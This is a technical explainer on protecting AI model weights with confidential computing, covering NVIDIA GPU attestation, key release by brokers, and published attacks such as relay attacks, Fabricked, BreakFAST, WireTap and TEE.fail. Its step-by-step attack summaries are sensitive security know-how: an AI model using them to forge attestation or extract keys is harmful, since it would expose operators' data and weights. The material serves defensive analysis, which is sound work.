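Attestation identifies the GPU but doesn't hide the data sent to it. Traffic between the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, passes through memory and connections that the host can read, so the two need shared keys to encrypt it. They create these keys with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions.

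NVIDIA describes two parts to setting up the session: a Diffie-Hellman key exchange and the retrieval of the attestation report. In the elliptic-curve form of the exchange, the driver picks a random number a and sends aG, where G is the curve's standard point. The GPU System Processor (GSP) picks b and sends bG. Each side multiplies what it receives by its own number:

a(bG) = b(aG) = abG

The host sees aG and bG, but nobody knows a practical way to compute abG from them.

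The key exchange alone doesn't prove to the driver that it is communicating directly with the GPU. A hostile hypervisor could perform one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. SPDM addresses this by having the GPU sign the exchange with a certified key. The attestation report is still necessary, because an authenticated GPU may be running vulnerable firmware.

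The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from their shared secret:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2, the secure processor | Work from user programs (2), work from kernel drivers (2), erasing memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Data moving into and out of the GPU's protected memory | 32 |

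The last number comes from the H100's eight copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and within each direction for user programs and kernel drivers, which makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys.

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. Someone who gets a user program's key for one copy engine can't use it to decrypt the kernel driver's traffic or recover the shared secret. But anyone with the shared secret can derive all 44 keys. The kernel driver has that secret, so a malicious driver can expose all the traffic the keys protect.

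NVIDIA has changed how it divides work among keys. Its earlier drivers signed memory-erasing commands with the same key as other kernel work for SEC2. Later drivers have two keys just for erasing memory, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that only one was in use.

The GPU loses its session keys when it resets. A thief who obtains a session's keys can read that session's data, but would need the attestation key or the device identity key to impersonate the GPU to a new verifier.

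### Which processor signs the report?

Public sources disagree about which of the H100's internal processors performs attestation:

- A 2023 NVIDIA talk, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* recounts, assigned the job to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
- NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, reportedly the only processor that can read the device identity key.
- A reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes an "attestation partition" on the GSP that signs the messages.

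The Linux kernel documentation calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust and describes no role for SEC2 in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It doesn't identify the processor that signs reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also links the device identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, which is hard to reconcile with a key that only SEC2 can read. The accounts could be consistent if one processor holds the identity key and another uses the attestation key, but NVIDIA has not published enough to confirm this.

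According to the study, the choice makes no difference to security because both the FSP and SEC2 are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for a remote verifier, which sees only the signature. The choice matters more to someone reviewing the design. The GSP runs a large program that processes commands from the driver, so a reviewer would want to know whether a bug in that program could allow access to the attestation key.

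Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because NVIDIA has not published detailed specifications for these processors, most of the firmware is closed, and the security features are built on many older mechanisms. The researchers had to add monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers, intercept calls from its closed software, and compare the results with patents. They could observe messages entering and leaving the GPU but not what happened inside.

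### A genuine GPU in the wrong machine

A report can pass every check even if the GPU that signed it is not in the computer the verifier contacted. Suppose an attacker has machine A, which contains a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and machine B, which has no protection. The verifier sends its nonce to B, which forwards it to A. The GPU in A signs a fresh report, and B returns it as its own. The nonce, certificates and measurements are all correct, but the customer's data goes to B.

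In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that this works in practice. They ran two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection, and passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a different computer. They had to forge the Intel processor's report with a key they had extracted through a physical attack, but the GPU's report was real.

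Binding is the proof that a GPU and a confidential virtual machine belong together. Giving both the same nonce doesn't achieve this, since the attacker can forward the nonce to as many machines as necessary. With current drivers, the proof has to go through the software in the virtual machine:

1. The processor signs a report that contains measurements of the virtual machine's software, including the GPU driver.
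2. The driver sets up an SPDM session with the GPU and authenticates it.
3. The software gets the GPU's report from the device at the other end of that session and includes a hash of it in the processor's report.

Intel's processor report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with its own data, which is enough space for a hash. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that uses this field so that the processor's signature also covers the GPU's report and details of the server.

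That signature proves only that the virtual machine's software supplied the GPU report. Modified software could fetch a report from another computer and insert it in the same field. The binding therefore depends on accurate measurements of the virtual machine, and it fails if an attacker can forge the processor's report.

Newer hardware can do part of this work. With Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, a trusted component on the processor side authenticates the device, and the hardware encrypts the link to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* noted that NVIDIA's driver did not yet support this for Hopper or Blackwell, although Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

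Even after successful attestation, a hostile host could intercept the company's reply and read the secret. To prevent this, the virtual machine can generate a temporary key pair and include the public key in its signed evidence. The company encrypts the secret with that key, so only the virtual machine can decrypt it.

### GPU-only and combined attestation

Intel offers both GPU-only attestation and a combined check of the processor and GPU. It recommends the combined check for confidential computing because the GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine to manage its work and data.

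A check of the GPU alone can miss a modified kernel driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer loaded such a driver and found that GPU attestation still passed. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver. Since the kernel driver has the session's shared secret, a malicious version could reveal the customer's data even though GPU attestation had passed. The virtual machine's measurements therefore have to cover the driver.

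| Question | GPU only | Processor and GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the GPU genuine, with known firmware? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the processor protect the virtual machine's memory? | No evidence | Yes |
| Is the kernel driver unmodified? | No evidence | Only if the virtual machine's measurements cover it |
| Is this GPU attached to this virtual machine? | No evidence | Only if the evidence is bound |

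GPU-only attestation still has uses. An owner who trusts the host can use it to find counterfeit cards or outdated firmware, for example.

Intel's client collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU. Intel checks the virtual machine's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one signed token. Combining the results doesn't bind them to each other, so a customer should still ask what ties this GPU to this virtual machine.

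In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft written for Microsoft's cloud, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format with a field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The customer is supposed to release secrets only if every component is both bound and trusted. The field is optional, so a cautious customer should treat its absence as "unknown".

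The draft also has a field that records why a GPU's report was requested. A data-centre operator may request a report through a management connection just to check the hardware. The purpose field helps prevent anyone from using the result of that check to obtain secrets meant for a confidential virtual machine.

The format allows several GPUs but assumes that they don't share confidential data directly with each other. A large model split across GPUs often requires such sharing, so its owner would need additional evidence about the connections between the GPUs.

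### Local and vendor-run verification

The verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine or as an outside service. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a confidential AI system in which software inside the virtual machine challenges the GPU. This is convenient, but a remote customer can rely on the result only if the processor's report shows that the checking software is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could replace that software with a program that always reports success.

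NVIDIA also runs a remote attestation service, which checks the evidence and returns a signed result. Customers who use it don't have to maintain the checking software, but they depend on the service being available. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the combined check finishes. If the service is down, Intel issues no token.

Intel can use a local verifier instead, but the verifier still gets reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores copies of this data for sites without internet access. NVIDIA offers it to customers who sign an agreement. The stored revocation data can be out of date, so the customer has to decide how old a copy to accept.

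Local verification reduces dependence on NVIDIA's servers, but the verifier still depends on NVIDIA to make the chip, sign the firmware, certify the identity key and publish the reference values. An independent verifier can catch a mistake in the final comparison, but it has no source other than NVIDIA for the correct hashes.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values, but the firmware may still have flaws. The Trusted Computing Group likewise says that software hashes in general become meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Customers can't audit most of NVIDIA's firmware because it is closed.

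Even known flaws may be easy to miss in a summary. In the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, the overall status is "affirming", but the details list the processor's firmware as out of date and cite two security advisories. The GPU section is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for its fuses or some of its firmware. These values are illustrative and don't come from a real server, but they show why a policy should check the details as well as the overall status.

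The report also describes the system only at a single moment. Kostal and colleagues require the operator to block later changes, such as attaching another GPU, because the attestation result doesn't update when the system changes. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. An unsafe change could go unnoticed for most of that time, and if a secret has already leaked, a later failed attestation can't undo the leak.

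The attestation report also does not show where the chip is. This matters because confidential computing does not protect against some physical attacks, which the data centre must prevent. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the virtual machine's evidence to a TPM in the same server, so that a verifier can recognise a machine from a trusted data centre. The decentralized system more simply requires later requests from a virtual machine to come from the same internet address. This makes it harder to move a copied disk elsewhere, but an attacker may be able to route traffic through the original address. A customer could also accept only specific processors that it knows to be in secure buildings, though someone would have to keep the list accurate.

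Finally, the report doesn't show that the workload is benign. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, not the model or program a user runs on it, so the report can be equally valid whether the GPU runs malware or an approved model. The processor's measurements can identify the virtual machine's starting software, but they reveal little about later workloads if that software runs whatever a user sends it. An owner who wants to restrict the workload needs measured software that blocks unapproved programs, or an accelerator that checks each program itself, as the SL5 draft requires.

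## What the keys protect when the host is compromised

An attacker who controls the host may be able to expose the data a chip's key protects without stealing the key, by getting the chip to use the key on their behalf or to sign a false statement with it.

A buyer might expect three different guarantees from a hardware-bound key:

- Nobody can copy the key.
- Nobody can use the key without permission.
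- Every statement the key signs is true.

Someone who copies the key can sign anything, which defeats all three guarantees. Fuses, locks and key vaults determine whether the key can be copied. Even if it can't be, the other two guarantees can fail, because firmware controls who can use the key, and a signed statement is only as accurate as the measurements behind it.

In the relay attack on NVIDIA's attestation, the attacker used a genuine GPU report to vouch for the wrong machine, without copying the GPU's key.

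### Releasing a key only after attestation

Suppose a developer wants to run a valuable model in a rented data centre without letting the data centre's owner copy the weights. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor of such services describes a way to do this. With a GPU added, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre. The decryption key goes to a key broker, a service that holds keys and the conditions for releasing them.
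2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine with the approved inference program and a GPU in confidential mode.
3. The broker sends a nonce. The virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, along with a temporary public key.
4. If the evidence meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over their encrypted session.

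NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* sets similar conditions for its own reference design. The broker must refuse to release the key if any evidence, reference value or policy doesn't match. It must also log each release without recording prompts, weights or keys.

This arrangement moves trust from the host's owner to whoever runs the broker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not stop, along with vulnerable inference code and a malicious virtual machine image from the model's developer. A customer who sends private data to the model therefore has to trust an image that the developer may not let them inspect.

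The broker must also identify which program will receive the key. A processor's report usually covers only the software present when the virtual machine starts. Confidential AI runs many customers' programs in containers, isolated packages of software that start later inside the same virtual machine. Two such containers have the same attestation report, so a broker that checked only the report could give one container's key to the other. The company's system adds an identity for each container, and a container with a different program or different start-up arguments gets no key.

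People can also enter the virtual machine legitimately. *EnclaveX* points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to manage containers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. The processor's memory encryption does not prevent this. As a defence, EnclaveX measures the application separately, releases keys only to that application and disables memory dumps. These protections run inside the virtual machine, so they depend on its kernel to enforce them against the administrator.

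### What a hostile host can try

University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that can give an ordinary program full control of the host. The program repeatedly accesses GPU memory until nearby bits flip, corrupting the GPU's record of where data is stored, and then exploits flaws in the driver. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, this took under 20 seconds. The attack could also steal other users' cryptographic keys while they were briefly in GPU memory. Software often puts keys in ordinary memory, where they lack the protection of a chip's fuses or key vault.

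Now suppose that an attacker with full control of the host wants the developer's weights.

A compromised host should not be able to read the GPU's identity and attestation keys. The key to the model weights is more exposed because the virtual machine needs it in memory, and only the processor's isolation of that memory keeps the host from reading it.

**Load altered firmware.** The GPU's signature check stops unsigned firmware, and its measurements let the broker refuse an old, vulnerable version.

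An attacker who controls the host can switch confidential mode off, but the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* interprets NVIDIA's patents to mean that the GPU then deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can read it. The attacker gets an unprotected GPU with no weights in it, and the broker won't supply the key again while confidential mode is off.

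**Substituting another GPU.** The host decides which GPU each virtual machine gets. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting to properties of AI models, therefore requires the virtual machine to check the GPU's attestation before trusting the GPU. A fake GPU fails this check, but another genuine GPU with approved firmware passes. This is harmless unless someone has tampered with that chip or stolen its key. A developer worried about this can list the individual chips that may receive the key.

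An attacker with a valid account can send the model authorised requests like any other user. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to train an imitation. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the approved program is running as intended.

The host's owner can cut service by turning off the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the virtual machine. Most designs of this kind, including NVIDIA's, don't try to prevent this.

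| Attempt | Result | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the GPU's private keys | Fails | Key storage inside the GPU |
| Read the weights' key | Fails if the processor's isolation holds | Processor's protection of the virtual machine's memory |
| Load unsigned GPU firmware | Fails | Signature check |
| Load old signed GPU firmware | May load, but the broker withholds the key | Measurements and the broker's minimum versions |
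| Restart the GPU unprotected | Succeeds, but yields no weights | Memory wipe and the broker's policy |
| Substitute a fake GPU | Fails | Certificate chain |
| Substitute another genuine GPU | Succeeds unless the developer restricts the chips | List of permitted chips |
| Send authorised requests | Succeeds | The application's accounts and query limits |
| Cut service | Succeeds | The host controls power and network |

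### What the host can still see on an H100

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, tested how much of an H100 the host can no longer read in confidential mode. The host normally reads the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then on.

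| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With the mode on, only 1,042 fields still returned a value, down from about 333,000. This is good evidence that the GPU's internal firewall works, since the GPU itself does the blocking. But NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 are dangerous. They have asked NVIDIA to explain why these fields need to stay visible. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write to.

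The researchers then looked at data moving between the virtual machine and the GPU. This data passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read and change. They identified six paths:

| Path | What the host could learn or change |
| --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Readable headers and queue positions; possibly the order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Approximate transfer size, from timing |
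| Reports of memory faults | When a new fault occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Some unprotected queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory erasing | Readable commands; completion signals that the host can alter |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs | Unknown |

On the first path, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves its header readable. The header includes a sequence number, and the queue's own header contains pointers to the next commands to read and write. Changing those pointers might let a hostile host make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though the host can't read or forge their contents. The host might also send a false signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory.

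The researchers recommend encrypting these headers and making transfer times less revealing. They did not recover any model weights or session keys, so the leaks mostly reveal activity. But the weights normally travel on the CUDA path. NVIDIA keeps the software for that path closed, so the researchers could not examine it and could only reason about how it ought to work.

### Fabricked: a false report signed with a genuine key

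All of this assumes that the processor isolates the virtual machine properly. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that this isolation can fail on AMD's server processors without anyone stealing a key.

The attack targets Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Routing rules in this network determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are present. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, so AMD's security processor is supposed to lock the rules after the firmware sets them.

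As in the Mior attack described earlier, the target is the table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory:

1. Modified start-up firmware leaves out the two calls that tell the security processor to lock the rules. The security processor doesn't check whether they are locked.
2. The hypervisor adds a rule that sends the ownership table's addresses to a device.
3. The hypervisor asks the security processor to turn on SEV-SNP. The security processor writes the table's protective entries, but they go to the device and never reach memory.
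4. The hypervisor removes the rule. SEV-SNP now appears to be working, but the table in memory contains whatever the hypervisor put there, including permission to keep changing it.

The second step works because the hardware routes the security processor's requests differently from those of ordinary processor cores. When an address matches both a memory rule and a device rule, the cores' requests follow the memory rule, but the security processor's requests follow the device rule. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether this was a hardware bug or intentional.

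The corrupted table made two attacks possible. The first lets an attacker use a key without permission. AMD lets a hypervisor ask the security processor to decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but only if the virtual machine started in debug mode. One bit on an encrypted page stores this setting. The attacker can't choose the bit's value without the encryption key, but can overwrite the encrypted block with other data, which gives the bit a 50% chance of decrypting to 1, which turns debug mode on. Nothing detects a failed attempt, so the attacker can try again. In 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The security processor then decrypted the victim's memory on request, using a key that the attacker never saw.

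The second use breaks the guarantee that signed statements are true. The same page holds the virtual machine's measurement. The researchers started an approved virtual machine and saved its measurement, then started a modified one and overwrote its measurement with the saved one. In every attempt, the security processor signed a report that identified the modified machine as the approved one.

The experiments used a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting harm to integrity but none to confidentiality. That rating seems too low, since the researchers could read any of the victim's memory.

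AMD released the server fixes in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. Verifiers can require the SEV-SNP firmware's security version to be at least 5 on the 9005 series and 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series. On the 7003 series, the minimum is 29, and AMD also specifies a mitigation bit to check.

The remedy is this simple because the attestation key never leaked. A patched processor has a new versioned key, and an attacker running old firmware can't sign with it. Milan (the 7003 series) is the exception because attackers can extract its root seed. Protection against copying therefore still helps when the other two guarantees fail, because an update can then fix a flaw that might otherwise cause a permanent loss of identity.

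### BreakFAST: borrowing the security processor's authority

A second attack on the same network works on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde exploit operations on virtual machines that the hypervisor is allowed to request from the security processor, such as moving a page of memory.

AMD's chips contain internal devices whose settings the hypervisor can read but often can't change. However, the hypervisor can choose these devices' addresses. An attacker who controls the hypervisor makes a device's addresses overlap with the memory of a virtual machine they also control, then has the security processor write to that memory. The chip's internal network sends the write to the device instead. The device accepts it because the security processor has the highest of eight privilege levels, while the hypervisor has the lowest.

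The researchers used this to reach an undocumented device that can access the network's control settings. They used the device to turn off the check that prevents other devices from reading confidential virtual machines. They could then forge attestation and enable debug mode, succeeding every time in 1 to 25 milliseconds.

AMD assigned this attack CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. Giersfeld and colleagues propose specific fixes but regard the problem as systemic, because the hypervisor can change so much of the network on which the security processor relies. The Mior attack supports their view. A verifier should keep its minimum firmware versions current and not assume that the Fabricked fix solved the whole problem.

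### How a processor flaw reaches the GPU

None of these attacks touches a GPU, but either Fabricked or BreakFAST could expose the developer's weights. The attacker has two options.

One attack is to start a modified virtual machine that contains a program for copying the weights. The virtual machine obtains a genuine GPU report and sends it to the broker with a temporary public key. The forged processor report identifies the machine as the approved one, so the broker's checks pass and the broker sends the attacker the key to the weights.

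An attacker can also start the approved virtual machine, let it receive the key to the model weights, and then turn on debug mode. This lets the attacker read that key from the virtual machine's memory, along with the secret that protects its session with the GPU. Repeating the original attestation would not reveal the change if the attacker also restores the expected values before each report.

In both cases, the GPU's own keys remain secret and it reports its firmware accurately. But it can't measure the virtual machine or detect whether the host is reading the virtual machine's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* likewise concludes that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. The server in that study used an EPYC 9634 processor, from a series that AMD lists as affected.

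Vendors sometimes describe attestation without mentioning this dependence. Cohere, an AI company that offers a confidential inference service, states that host software can't pass off forged measurements as valid because the evidence comes from hardware keys. That may be true on a particular server with current firmware, but hardware keys alone don't guarantee it, since Fabricked forged such measurements on unpatched AMD processors.

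Intel's processors avoid these attacks because they use a different network, but they may still have similar flaws. Schlüter and colleagues could not run comparable tests because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. An earlier review by Google found no weakness to malicious start-up firmware, though it cited the lack of documentation as an obstacle.

Systems with several GPUs depend on the host in another way. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested confidential virtual machines on an eight-GPU NVIDIA Blackwell server. Groups of GPUs exchanged data over encrypted links, and two customers used separate groups at the same time without seeing each other's GPUs. But Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can check each GPU's attestation and the apparent health of the links, but not which version of Fabric Manager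 ran or how it set the switches to route traffic. The encryption should limit what misdirected traffic reveals, though nobody has published a test of this.

### Isolation controlled by the accelerator

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators to protect their memory even when the host is fully compromised. Data would arrive encrypted from its origin, be readable only inside the accelerator and leave encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's protections. The H100 study suggests a slight qualification, because NVIDIA's GPU itself blocks the host from its registers and memory. However, the GPU relies on the virtual machine to supply the work and hold the session keys, so the protection is only as good as the processor's.

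The draft cites a research design that removes the processor from this arrangement. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre AI chip. The model's developer and the user each agree on a secret key directly with the chip, which authenticates itself using keys derived from a fused secret and its firmware measurement. The host handles only encrypted data:

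1. The host copies the encrypted model and input into the chip's memory and queues the tasks to run.
2. When the host sends the command to start, the chip removes the host's access to that memory.
3. The chip checks the programs and their order against authentication codes from the developer and the user.
4. It decrypts the model and input, runs the tasks and encrypts the output with the user's key.
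5. It gives the host access to the encrypted output and erases the input before reusing its memory.

Step 2 must come before step 4. If the chip decrypted the weights while the host still had access, even for a moment, the host could copy them. If the chip can't confirm that the host has lost access, it stops.

Step 3 addresses the composition attack that the SL5 draft warns about. If a hostile host adds a correctly signed task that copies weights into the output, the sequence no longer matches its authentication code and the chip will not run the sequence.

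In this design, a flaw like Fabricked would not expose the weights, because the processor never has the key. The host can still withhold service, and an authorised user can still try to imitate the model by querying it. Dhar and colleagues exclude both, as well as side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

In tests, protection generally slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1%. A model with 125 million parameters slowed by 16% with a 50-token input but only 0.91% with 2,000 tokens, and it took 50 to 71% longer to load. All these tests processed one request at a time on a single chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. A current frontier model would need many chips, which would have to authenticate each other and encrypt the traffic between them. The study did not test this setup.

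Ascend-CC also concentrates trust in the accelerator. The accelerator's control processor runs a small version of Linux, and its firmware includes a task scheduler and a memory manager. A bug in any of these could be as damaging as one in AMD's security processor. The security analysis is informal, and nobody has published an attack study of Ascend-CC comparable to the work on AMD. Ascend-CC is a good demonstration that an accelerator can exclude the host, but it does not yet show that a real product would do so reliably.

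While such chips remain unavailable, the SL5 draft also proposes the cruder defence of physically limiting the bandwidth leaving a Weight Enclave, so that an attacker who defeats everything else still can't send out a large model quickly.

### What protected mode costs on Blackwell

If confidential mode were very slow, companies would be tempted to leave it off. Two studies from mid-2026 measured its speed on Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by staff at Confidential AI, tested the B200. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, another company in this field, tested the B300.

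| Work | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving, tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Serving, tuned software | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| Serving, tuned software | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Serving, one common default setup | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| Serving, default software | 1 B300 | 13–27% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

Calculation inside the GPU is almost unaffected. On a B300, multiplying large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the virtual machine and the GPU. A single program's transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and each command on a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer to submit.

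Much of this overhead is avoidable. A program that submits 181 separate commands to produce each token incurs the extra 12 microseconds 181 times. In a test on a B200, this made each step 2.41 times slower. Recording the commands in advance and submitting them as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. By default, vLLM tries to overlap data transfers with other work, but confidential mode forces the transfers to run one at a time. Turning off the overlap feature raised the speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Yin and Wang put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, but they measure it against an unprotected GPU that also has the feature turned off. The fastest unprotected setup reached 4,522 tokens per second, so an operator who switches to confidential mode would still lose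 about 9%. A further change to vLLM reduced the loss to about 8% under heavier load, though Yin and Wang couldn't repeat that test.

Restarts can also be slow. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load into a protected GPU with the default software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several transfer channels in advance and using them in parallel. Faster loading also reduces the downtime a hostile host can cause with a single forced restart.

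Both companies benefit if confidential computing appears to add little overhead, and many of the B300 figures come from single runs. But they also published their unfavourable results, and they agree on where the overhead arises. An overhead of a few percent is a realistic target for serving a model with carefully tuned software. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Both studies measured only performance, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

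### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attaching release conditions to encrypted weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for a developer to let customers run a model on their own infrastructure without giving them a usable copy of the weights.

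The process closely resembles the worked example, but whether the broker also needs GPU evidence depends on the policy. A common format for these conditions would save developers from negotiating and building them separately for each customer.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol's rules, but not that any chip's evidence is genuine. Pogorelec notes that a developer has to test the chip's evidence separately on the machine that will run the model.

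The standard also can't correct for the failures described above. A broker that follows it would still release the key to a machine that presents a report forged through Fabricked, unless the developer's policy excluded the vulnerable firmware. The broker also can't distinguish a signature made inside a chip from one made with an extracted key, a limit that OPAQUE acknowledges.

Developers also may not be able to withdraw access immediately. A broker can refuse to release the key again, but a machine that already has the weights in memory could keep using them until it restarts. Stopping it sooner would require the approved program to check regularly for permission and shut down if it gets no answer. This would give a hostile host another way to interrupt the service, by blocking the broker's replies.

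## Defending the keys against physical attack

Fabricked and BreakFAST needed only control of the host's software. An attacker who also has physical access to the server has other ways to get a key, some of which require less than $200 in parts.

| Route | Access it needs | What it can expose | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bus | Minutes inside an open server | Keys and data that the processor keeps in ordinary memory | Memory encryption that never repeats and detects old data; keeping keys on the chip |
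| Power use and emissions | A probe on or near the board while the chip repeats a calculation | The key in that calculation | Masking, shielding and limits on how often the chip uses a key |
| Voltage or clock | Wiring on the board and repeated restarts | Any secret that the boot ROM gives to approved firmware | Glitch detectors and repeated checks |
| Inside of the package | A laboratory, and usually the loss of the chip | Fuses and signals on internal wires | Protective layers and sensors |

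### WireTap and TEE.fail

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket and record the traffic between them. A confidential virtual machine's data is encrypted there, but the memory addresses are not. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the addresses alone reveal a protected program's pattern of memory use. Equipment for this kind of attack reportedly cost about $170,000, which made the attack easy to dismiss.

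In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) that needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. SGX protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers recovered the attestation key within 45 minutes on a server with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5.

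TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and extended the attack to DDR5, again for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from Intel servers whose attestation status was "UpToDate", meaning no security update was missing. Each of these servers has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign its attestation reports. With a stolen copy of this key, the researchers certified their own signing keys and could produce a valid report for any virtual machine, including one with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

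These forged reports enabled the relay attack described earlier, in which GPU work ran unprotected while NVIDIA's attestation passed. The researchers did not extract the GPU's own fused key.

### Why encryption did not hide the key

Intel's and AMD's servers encrypt memory deterministically. The encrypted value C depends on three things:

C = E(k, a, m)

Here k is the encryption key, a is the memory address and m is the data. The formula doesn't change over time, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, an observer sees one of two encrypted values. An observer who learns which one means "yes" can read every later answer without the key.

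Signing code can leak a key in this way. To make an elliptic-curve signature, the processor picks a secret number and uses it in a long calculation. Many programs speed this up with a small table of precomputed values, and a few bits of the secret number determine which entry the program reads next. An observer who recognises the entries by their encrypted form learns those bits. Anyone who knows the entire secret number can work out the private key from the signature, so Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

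Intel's older SGX for desktop computers resisted this because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this encryption method on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

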